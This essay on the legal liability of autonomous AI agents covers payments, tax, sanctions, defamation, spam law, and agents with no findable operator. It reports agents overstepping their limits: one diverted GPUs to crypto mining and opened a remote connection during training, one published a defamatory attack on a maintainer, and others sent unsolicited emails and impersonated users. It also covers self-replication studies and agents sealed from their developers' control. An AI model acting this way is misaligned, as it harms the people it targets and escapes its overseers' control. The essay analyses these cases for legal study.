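An agent can also use resources without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents, by having it practise tasks with tools on cloud servers. Although none of its tasks called for it, during training the agent diverted some of the graphics chips to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone control the machine remotely.

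The training results gave no sign of this. The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. When the alerts continued, they compared their times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

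Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team then tightened the restrictions on the model. The headline overstates the evidence. The paper doesn't report how much was mined or who would have received the coins, and it describes the mining as a side effect of training, so the incident is weak evidence that the agent was trying to fund itself.

The mining case is better evidence of what a host can detect. Mining uses a lot of computing power and produces recognisable traffic, so a firewall can catch it without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. The team also needed its own training records to find the cause, and an ordinary host would not have those. The freelance agent would have little reason to mine, since a $20 server has no graphics chips and would earn almost nothing.

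### How long $500 lasts

The freelance agent's money runs out after a number of days equal to

balance ÷ (daily cost − daily earnings)

An agent that earns as much as it costs to run can keep running indefinitely. The table assumes no earnings and rent of $20 per 30-day month, or 67 cents a day. The first row uses OpenClaw's default timer and the two cents per wake-up assumed earlier. The other two rows draw on costs from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with six OpenClaw-based agents that had to pay their own running costs.

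| How the agent runs | Cost per day with rent | $500 lasts | Earnings needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes every 30 minutes, at 2 cents each time | $1.63 | 307 days | $49 |
| Wakes every 5 minutes, at 3 cents each time | $9.31 | 54 days | $279 |
| Works steadily, using $15 a day on the model | $15.67 | 32 days | $470 |

Masumori and colleagues first woke the agents on a five-minute timer, and one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. The agents started with $600, and none earned enough to continue. From 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day to keep them running. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a collection of essays that one agent had written and published. This was the first money any of the agents earned outside a task the researchers had set.

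People sometimes hire an agent that writes to them. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes commissioning an article from Sarah Kelly, an agent that runs on a platform named iLands. According to the agent, a day of running costs between a few hundred and a few thousand credits, at about 1,000 credits to the dollar. The $8 would last nearly four weeks at 300 credits a day, or less than three days at 3,000.

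To break even, the freelance agent would have to sell six or seven such articles a month on the cheapest plan and 59 on the most expensive. Bronsdon paid partly out of curiosity, and later articles by an agent about its own running costs may be harder to sell. On the other hand, the *OpenLife* agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, and they chose their own work instead of competing for ordinary jobs.

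An agent can run for a long time without breaking even. If the freelance agent earned $1 a day on the cheapest plan, its $500 would last about 800 days.

### Whose money it is

Only people and organisations can legally own property, so the freelance agent owns nothing. The operator put the $500 in the wallet and still owns it. The operator also owns the fees from clients, because they are earned under the operator's contracts. If the agent funded a "child" agent, the operator would own any money the child held or earned, even if its makers called it independent.

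Whoever holds the private key controls the money but does not necessarily own it. In *ByBit v Ho Kai Xin* (2023), Singapore's High Court held that a payroll worker who had diverted millions of dollars in stablecoins to herself held them on trust for ByBit. If an agent obtained coins by fraud, its operator would likewise have no right to keep them. In England and Wales, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that an asset can be property even if it is neither a physical thing nor an enforceable right, the two traditional categories.

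A host may be able to keep rent that an agent pays with stolen cryptocurrency. Many American states have adopted Article 12, a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Article 12, someone who takes control of a digital asset for value, in good faith and without notice of another person's claim to it, generally gets it free of that claim. A host that had already received a complaint about the theft would find it harder to rely on this rule.

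Victims have more trouble collecting when an agent controls money that its operator owns. A court can order a bank to hand over an operator's savings, but no company can hand over the contents of a self-custodied wallet. If the operator has a copy of the key, the court can order the operator to pay and punish a refusal. If the only copy is on the rented server, whoever has the disk may be able to take the money. A host's snapshot of the server would contain the key, but a host that used the key without a court order would risk a claim for taking the operator's property.

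### Who owes the tax

The operator also owes tax on what the agent earns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes payment in cryptocurrency as income, at its dollar value on the day it arrives. Since *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), American courts have rejected arguments similar to one an operator might make, that the agent earned the fee and only the agent can spend it. The husband in that case had agreed to split his earnings with his wife and still owed tax on all of them.

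The sums are usually small. An agent that earns $49 a month and spends it all on hosting and model calls makes no profit, and an operator who runs it as a business can generally deduct those costs. In the UK, people with trading income of £1,000 a year or less usually owe no tax on it.

Keeping records may be more of a burden than paying the tax. The IRS treats cryptocurrency as property, so spending it counts as selling it. If the freelance agent's $500 were in bitcoin that rose to $600 before the agent spent it, the operator would have a taxable gain of $100. An agent that made one small purchase at each wake-up would make 17,520 of these sales in a year. With a stablecoin the gains are close to zero, but the operator still needs records to show that.

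### Mistaken payments

If an agent buys the wrong thing with its operator's bank account or card, the payment probably counts as legally authorised. For American consumer bank accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its regulations define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. This definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission.

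An agent is not a person, so a court might instead hold that the consumer made the transfer using a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's browser. The consumer bears the loss either way. The credit card rules have a similar result, because someone with apparent authority can make an authorised charge. In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, so authorisation may depend on whether the bank's terms let customers give an agent access.

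A thief who uses a stolen card number, by contrast, has no authority from anyone. The hardest case is an agent that follows planted instructions and sends money to a criminal. American regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal tricks a consumer into revealing a password and uses it to make the transfer, but generally not if the consumer is tricked into sending the money. A deceived agent is closer to the second situation, because it had permission to pay and made the payment itself.

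These protections do not help with a self-custodied wallet, because no bank or card company backs it. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the rules on electronic transfers to some digital currency accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May.

The operator may still have a claim against the recipient. Someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it, unless they gave something of value for it or have spent it in good faith. This rule would help an operator whose agent paid an invoice twice, but not the buyer of superseal.cc, because the seller supplied the domain that the agent had ordered.

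Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake in trades between computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on the trading platform Quoine, a customer's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the customer sued. The court looked at what the customer's programmer knew when writing the program, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. One judge dissented. The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and the person who wrote the freelance agent's instructions may have known nothing about the trades it would later make. A court might have to ask instead what the operator knew when they last reviewed the agent's work.

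### Payments to sanctioned parties

Suppose the database that sold the company address for one cent belongs to someone under American sanctions. The US Treasury's sanctions office can impose civil penalties without proof of fault, so an American operator would be liable even if the operator did not know about the sanctions and the agent had not detected them. The maximum penalty is twice the payment or a fixed amount of more than $370,000, whichever is greater. The office considers the size of the payment, what the person knew and what precautions they took, so a one-cent payment is far more likely to lead to a warning than a penalty. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

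Since 2022, the UK has also been able to impose civil penalties for sanctions breaches without proof of knowledge. EU sanctions rules protect people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them. An operator who never looked at the agent's payments might still struggle to show that they had no reasonable cause for suspicion.

The facilitator could be liable too if it is an American company that helped process the payment. The Treasury publishes wallet addresses that belong to sanctioned parties, so wallet software or a facilitator can check the recipient before the payment goes through. This catches only known addresses, and anyone can create a new one for free. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting the agent to approved recipients, but this gives up a main attraction of x402, which is that an agent can buy from sellers it finds by itself.

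A host does not become responsible for its customer's payment just by running the machine. But it risks violating sanctions itself if it rents a machine to a sanctioned customer, and a host that does not ask customers for their names has little way of knowing whether they are sanctioned.

### Which companies must check for money laundering

Anti-money-laundering law requires certain businesses to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In the United States these include banks and money transmitters, which accept money or cryptocurrency from one person and pass it to another person or place. Exchanges that sell cryptocurrency for customers count as money transmitters, as do companies that hold customers' private keys. Under 2019 guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, someone who uses their own wallet to buy things for themselves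 is not a money transmitter, and companies that only supply wallet software generally aren't either.

Hosts are usually outside these rules as well. The federal definition of a money transmitter excludes companies that provide only communication or network access services, and those that handle money only as part of selling some other service. A host that accepts bitcoin as rent is selling computing, so it would usually fall under the second exclusion. It could become a money transmitter if it kept customers' funds in wallets it controlled and paid other companies on their agents' behalf, for example by adding such a wallet to a managed agent service.

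An x402 facilitator's position is less certain. The facilitator moves a payment from buyer to seller, which sounds like transmission, but it never holds the money and can't redirect a payment the buyer has signed. The 2019 guidance gives considerable weight to who controls the funds, which favours the facilitator.

Rules in Europe and Singapore have roughly the same scope, covering exchanges and companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers. EU rules also require such a company to check whether a customer controls a self-custodied wallet when the customer moves more than €1,000 to or from it. An operator's $500 transfer to an agent's wallet would fall below that threshold.

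These rules depend on money passing through a regulated company at some point. With the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol, it does at every purchase. With a self-custodied wallet, the check typically happens once, when a person buys the cryptocurrency. If the agent earns its coins from other wallets and spends them at hosts that accept cryptocurrency, there may be no check at all. Requiring hosts to examine the source of each payment would close some of that gap, but a host that collects $20 a month would have to spend much of it on compliance.

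The criminal law on money laundering applies to everyone, including hosts with no duty to check their customers. A host can commit a crime if it knows its rent comes from fraud and takes the money to help the fraud continue.

### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

Circle, which issues USDC, can add a wallet address to a blocklist in the token's software, which stops the address from sending or receiving USDC no matter who has the private key. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 this way after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscured where cryptocurrency came from. The GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers to follow anti-money-laundering rules and to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

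If the freelance agent's $500 is in USDC, the agent therefore does not fully control it, even though it holds the private key. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way, because it has no issuer. A court order takes days at best, and an agent can swap USDC for bitcoin in seconds. If it did so before the order arrived, it would keep its money.

A freeze also leaves the victim unpaid. The competitor whom the agent accused of theft would need a judgment against the operator and then a further order to reach the funds, unless the operator had staked money in advance for such claims. The competitor would probably struggle even to get a freeze, because issuers mostly act on orders from courts and governments, not on complaints.

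Anyone who asks for a freeze on an agent's wallet should first get the host to take a snapshot, because once the wallet is frozen the agent can't pay its hosting bill and the host may close the account.

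## Agents that send messages and publish without review

Unlike some payments, an email that 2,000 people have read can't be reversed. The freelance agent's operator could have required their own approval for outgoing mail but didn't. Operators made the same choice in two real cases in the winter of 2025–26. In one, an agent published an attack on a stranger. In the other, a group of agents sent strangers thank-you notes, which some recipients resented.

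### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He told his story in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it began to require a human who understood each change. On 10 February 2026, Shambaugh therefore rejected code from "MJ Rathbun", an OpenClaw agent with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project had also set the task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken.

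The agent responded with a 1,100-word article on its own website. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information. The article claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and feared competition, and it presented some invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article in the Matplotlib discussion.

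Shambaugh's third post on The Shamblog analyses GitHub records showing that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. An apology followed on Wednesday, but the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's article. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. Ars withdrew its article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts this with his own case, where nobody had yet come forward to take responsibility for the agent.

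### What the operator did and didn't do

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to the operator's statement, quoted in the fourth post on The Shamblog, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which may have been rented or on the operator's own computer. The agent had its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

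The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own timers and blog frequently. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator later apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days.

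The agent's personality file included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground and champion free speech. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private material, and everything else was "fair game". These instructions don't resemble the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

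Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in an ordinary chat. The speed and the 59-hour stretch of activity suggest that software did the writing, but they don't show what the operator typed during that time. Willison (2026) points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it is easy to prompt a bot into such behaviour while staying in full control. The best evidence would be the transcripts on the virtual machine. The model providers' logs could help check them, but each provider would have logged only part of the activity.

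### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which agents built on different companies' models pursue a shared goal. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), describes what followed in a model-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. On the first day, one agent sent 24 thank-you emails and another sent 11. By Christmas Day, one of them had counted 157 acts. The agents carefully checked that each email had gone out, but they had very few replies to show that anyone was pleased. One agent learned that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address, even if their profile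 hides it.

One of those emails reached Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed how the agent found Pike's address and emailed him. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who also received one, replied only "Stop."

On 26 December the organisers told the agents to send no unsolicited emails, and about half an hour later they also banned comments and code proposals on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, said the organisers should probably have acted sooner. The agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most with factual errors, though they had made up most of the addresses.

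Willison first thought the organisers should have taken away the email accounts instead of changing a prompt, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. Willison prefers that a human decide whether an agent may contact a stranger before it does so. Willison (2026) later made the same argument about another experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes.

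AI Village stopped sending the emails within about a day of the complaints because they named the project and its website. Some people still blamed Anthropic because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5". Shambaugh, by contrast, had nobody to complain to for almost a week.

### Whose fault counts when nobody read the text

To win a defamation case in the United States, a claimant must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. A private person must normally prove at least negligence. An agent can't be legally negligent, so a court would look at what the operator did before the agent wrote anything.

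Rathbun's operator would have trouble showing reasonable care. The operator could have read the agent's 1,100 words about a named person in a few minutes, but had told the agent not to ask. A comment from the agent's account argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. Negligence law gives this argument little support, because saying nothing until afterwards does little to show care.

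The content of the article would make it hard for Shambaugh to win a case. Calling someone insecure or prejudiced is usually opinion, which American law protects unless it implies false facts, so any claim would have to rest mainly on the invented details. The competitor has a stronger case, because an accusation of stealing from customers is a factual claim.

Public officials and public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the text did neither. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's files contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove the people responsible for publishing it knew it was false. By the same reasoning, a transcript in which the agent noted that it had no evidence would not prove what its operator knew.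 A senator might therefore lose a suit against an operator who paid no attention, though courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice.

The model's developer has a better defence than the operator. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The recipients of the freelance agent's emails had no such warning, but the developer could argue that it only returned a draft to the operator's software and that the operator published it.

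English defamation law does not require proof of fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had to compensate a barrister named Artemus Jones for printing a story about a character of the same name, whom it believed to be fictional. An operator who lets an agent publish would likewise struggle to avoid liability by pleading ignorance, although the claimant must now show serious harm to their reputation.

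### Leaving it online after a complaint

An operator who was careful at first can still become liable by failing to remove a defamatory message after learning of it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of a bar's toilet, and it stayed up after her husband told the bartender. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owner had republished the message by knowingly leaving it there. The same principle should apply to a website the operator controls.

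It isn't clear how long the article attacking Shambaugh stayed up. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that someone had already removed it, though a copy remained in GitHub's record of changes. Shambaugh later said the article was not taken down after the apology, and cited this as a sign that no human was watching. Both accounts could be right if the article came down a day or so after the apology.

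Notice has less effect on a claim that requires actual malice. In *Sullivan*, the court found that the newspaper's refusal to retract didn't prove actual malice, and left open whether a refusal ever could. Most American states count the time limit for suing from the first publication, so a victim doesn't get more time if the text stays online. The limit is one year in California and England.

Emails usually cannot be taken down once they are sent. A complaint would not change the operator's responsibility for the first 2,000 emails, but any excuse for the 500 sent after it would be very hard to believe.

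### Who "initiates" a bulk email

The main American law on marketing email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial message, which means originating it, transmitting it or procuring its transmission. More than one person can initiate the same message. To "procure" means to intentionally pay or induce "another person" to initiate the message on one's behalf. Companies that merely carry mail are exempt if they perform "routine conveyance", which means handling a message through an automatic technical process when "another person has identified the recipients or provided the recipient addresses".

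The exemption assumes that a human or a company made the list. In *ai promotion*, Sloan describes people who ask an AI to find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers and send each a customised email promoting a project. The agent, rather than the user, chooses the recipients. The freelance agent's operator did not ask for a mailing at all.

Under a literal reading of the definitions, the operator has not procured the emails, because the agent is not "another person", and the email company loses its exemption, because no person identified the recipients. A court can avoid both of these strange results by treating the agent as the operator's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant. The operator then originated the emails and, in law, chose the recipients, while the email company and the host only carried the emails. This seems the most likely reading, since Congress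 can hardly have meant to make carriers liable for a list of recipients they never saw.

The exemption is weaker for a host that also supplies the model and an email tool. Its model chooses who gets the messages and its servers send them, so a regulator could argue that the host identified the recipients. The host would answer that the model was acting for the customer, and no court appears to have decided the point. A company that supplies only the model doesn't transmit the email, so it would normally fall outside the Act unless it intentionally induced someone to send it.

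The Act covers only messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote something commercial, so it would not cover AI Village's thank-you notes. It might not cover the freelance agent's accusation either, unless the email also offered the operator's services. If the email did offer them, it needed an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out.

The Federal Trade Commission can seek an order to stop without proving that the sender knew of the violation, so an operator can't avoid one by failing to monitor the agent. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. A state can instead claim up to $250 for each unlawful email to its residents, for a maximum of $500,000 if all 2,000 recipients lived there. Neither the recipients nor the competitor can sue under the Act, but an internet provider that suffers harm can.

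Other countries are stricter. The EU and the UK generally require prior consent for marketing email to individuals. Singapore's Spam Control Act treats more than 100 similar messages in 24 hours as bulk. People who suffer loss can claim up to S$25 per message, or up to S$50,000 for the 2,000 emails.

### Agents that telephone people

American law is much stricter about calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally bans calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. If the freelance agent had called its 2,000 recipients with a synthetic voice, the operator could have owed them $1 million.

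The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of this Act. Those courts may well agree with the FCC anyway, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The Act is harder to apply to text messages. *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) limited its rule on automatic dialling to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent that looks up each person's number doesn't need such a generator.

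The FCC has treated a company that provides a calling platform as the caller only if it was closely involved in placing the calls, which an ordinary cloud host would not be.

### Duties to say that a sender is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation of July 2026 did not postpone it.

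It is unclear who counts as the "provider" of a self-assembled agent under the EU AI Act. The model developer supplied a component, OpenClaw's maintainers supplied the software that sends the messages, and the operator assembled and started the agent. The maintainers can't rely on the Act's exemption for open-source software, because it doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 50. An operator who runs the agent as a business might count as the provider of the finished system. It is also debatable whether a single email that invites no reply counts as an interaction under Article 50.

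A separate rule in Article 50 covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The deployer must disclose that the text is AI-generated unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Text that an agent publishes without human review doesn't qualify for that exception. Rathbun's articles about open-source software might have fallen under the rule if they had been published six months later and the operator had been in the EU and running the agent professionally.

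A narrower California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. The law requires intent to mislead, so it probably doesn't cover an operator who never considered what the agent would call itself.

These duties also depend on the software behaving as its designers intended. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that imitated a wiki administrator's username by swapping one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Disclosure would not have solved Shambaugh's problem, because he already knew he was dealing with an AI but did not know its operator's name. He has since called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners.

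### What the competitor can do

The competitor should first ask a recipient to forward one of the emails as an attachment, which preserves the headers showing where the email came from. Several companies can then help.

| Whom to ask | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The site carrying the text, if the agent also published it | Remove the page and keep the account's records | Copies may survive elsewhere |
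| The email company | Stop further mail and preserve the sent folder | It can't recall delivered mail |
| The host | Disconnect the machine and copy its disk | The victim may not know which host it is |
| The model provider | Preserve the prompts and refuse further service | It may have served only part of the work |

In this case, the complaint should go first to the email company, because its sent folder probably holds the only complete list of recipients outside the agent's machine. Without that list, nobody can send all 2,000 people a correction. The complaint should ask the company to suspend the account but preserve the folder. Shambaugh similarly asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain.

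Companies rarely give a customer's name to a stranger who asks. GitHub told The Register that whoever sets up a machine account is responsible for what the machine does, but GitHub's rules don't specify whether that person must answer complaints. In the United States, a competitor harmed by an agent's emails can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to subpoena the email provider. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, to protect anonymous speech. English courts can order a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. The email provider's sign-in records may then identify the cloud host, and the host's billing records may identify the operator.

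This can take months, so requests to preserve evidence should go out at once, before the model provider deletes its logs. If the agent switches models, as Rathbun did, the competitor may have to write to several providers without knowing which one handled the email.

Meanwhile, the competitor can publish a reply. Shambaugh spent hours writing his first post on the day he discovered the attack, and he thinks the post worked. He also understood how OpenClaw agents behave and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. But a reply on the competitor's website would reach few of the people who received the emails.

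If the operator is found, a prompt correction to the same 2,000 addresses may help the competitor more than a judgment. Suppose 1% of the recipients, or 20 people, would each have given the competitor $500 of work. The competitor would lose $10,000, and a defamation suit could easily cost more. The competitor might not have to identify those 20 people, because many American states let a court presume damage when someone falsely accuses a person of a serious crime or of dishonesty in their trade.

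## Agents with no operator who can be found

If nobody can find the freelance agent's operator, the competitor will have no one to write a correction to 2,000 people or pay a judgment. This can happen in four situations that call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one problem.

### Why the operator is missing

An anonymous operator still controls the agent but hides their name, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did. An operator who has lost interest may still be named in the host's billing records but no longer reads messages. Some operators deliberately give up control by locking themselves out of the agent's accounts, and may boast about it publicly. An agent could also copy itself to a machine that no person rented, in which case nobody set up the copy.

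| Situation | Whom a victim could sue | Could that person stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is anonymous | The operator, once someone identifies them | Yes |
| The operator has lost interest | The operator | Usually, if someone reaches them |
| The operator gave up control | The former operator, who may be easy to name | Only by means they kept |
| The agent copied itself | Perhaps whoever launched the original | Probably not |

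All four look the same from outside. When the competitor sends an email, either nobody replies or the agent does. An anonymous operator also has a reason to pretend the agent is acting alone, so a claim that an agent has no operator deserves suspicion until someone has checked who pays its bills.

Loss of interest is probably the most common of the four cases. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent able to pay for itself may keep running after its operator gets bored or disappears. This case is the easiest legally, because a person who forgets about a running agent could have stopped it and is as liable as any other careless operator.

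### Agents sealed off from their makers

Nous Research, which maintains the Hermes runtime, helped build an agent that its own developers could not steer. In its post on the experiment, Nous Research explains that the developer of a social media agent usually has the password too, so readers can't tell who wrote what, and a promise not to interfere proves nothing. It says the team solved this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter while a program is running.

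The agent was called TEE_HEE, and sealing it took three steps:

1. The software created the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet inside the protected area, and the key never left it.
2. The developers handed over an email account and a Twitter account. The software gave both new passwords that no person had seen and closed the other ways into the accounts.
3. The processor signed a certificate containing a fingerprint of the software and the name of the Twitter account. Anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code.

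After that, the developers could not post as TEE_HEE or change its program. But the software would disclose the passwords after seven days so that a person could take the accounts back. The developers could also stop the agent at any time by switching off the single machine it ran on, and the outside service that ran its language model could have stopped serving it.

A developer who gives up those remaining powers as well can still be to blame if the agent then harms someone. The developer had no means of stopping the agent on the day of the harm, but is to blame for having sealed it earlier, just as a driver too drunk to brake in time is to blame for having driven drunk. In a negligence case, the missing off switch would count as an omitted precaution. Because keeping a switch is a very small burden, leaving it out could be negligent under the Learned Hand formula even if the expected harm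 were small.

The developer's best defense of sealing an agent is that people who entrust money to it may want proof that its maker can't steal the money. But a developer can give up the power to steer an agent and still keep the power to stop it. TEE_HEE's makers did this, and it was enough to prove they weren't writing the agent's posts. A developer who also gives up the power to stop an agent needs a much better reason. Without one, they have probably increased their responsibility, even though they have nothing left to supervise.

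The nearest precedent is Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers had made part of the software impossible to change. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the government could not sanction that part, because software nobody can control is not property. But in August 2025, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. Prosecutors had relied partly on features he still controlled, such as the website, so the verdict doesn't settle whether a developer who kept no control could be convicted. The two outcomes suggest that giving up control may protect software from sanctions more than it protects developers from prosecution.

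Sealing also means that a host that copies the agent's disk may get only encrypted data. But the certificate could have settled the main dispute about MJ Rathbun, which is whether a human typed the attack on Shambaugh. It would not have revealed the operator's name, because it identifies only software and an account.

### Lucy, and agents that copy themselves

In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, P. A. Lopez (2026) observes that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that someone starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, with web access, an email account and a wallet. For unknown reasons, Lucy creates a new wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez says that nobody has yet documented such an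 agent, but that no technical barrier prevents one.

The teenager was once Lucy's operator. A court would ask whether the teenager should have expected an agent with those tools to copy itself, and each published experiment on self-copying makes that harder to deny. But the link to the teenager would be hard to prove, because the new server's records lead only to a wallet. Qu and colleagues write that copies may also change their strategies and make further copies, until their behaviour no longer resembles anything the original author designed.

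If Lucy relies on a commercial model, it only has to copy its instructions, memory and keys, but the model's provider can still cut it off. Copying a large open-weights model as well avoids that, but Lucy would have to pay for a far more powerful machine than a $20 server.

There is little evidence that agents can earn that much. None of the six agents in the *OpenLife* experiment covered its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects, though models have improved a great deal since. They also mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but don't say what it cost to run. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce and trade resources without being told to, but this was a simulation, so they didn't have to persuade real customers to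 pay. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents that beg strangers for $20 and say they will be shut down without it, sometimes while posing as children.

Models' ability to copy themselves has advanced much faster. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication and found no credible threat. The models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that three open-weights Qwen models could each break into a vulnerable test server and install a complete working copy of themselves, which then did the same to another server.

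In the most recent results, from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 is the open-weights model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the attack on the company. Models small enough for cheap household devices could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps, so the results probably overstate what would work against a well-defended machine. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried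 other forms of reproduction, including one in which a model teaches its own offspring. Small models could replicate and evolve, but it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to teach its offspring.

Together, these results suggest that a Lucy is more likely to steal computing power than to pay for it. An agent running on hacked devices has no hosting bill and needs no customers. The devices' owners don't know it is there, and a victim would have no hosting company to contact.

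### Identity checks by hosts

A know-your-customer check would give the victim of an anonymous operator a first lead on who the operator is. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks in January 2024, as part of the same proposal that would have made hosts report foreign customers who train powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Hosts would establish whether each customer was foreign and, if so, record details such as name, address and source of payment, and verify the customer's identity. The proposal rested on Biden's order on AI and a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

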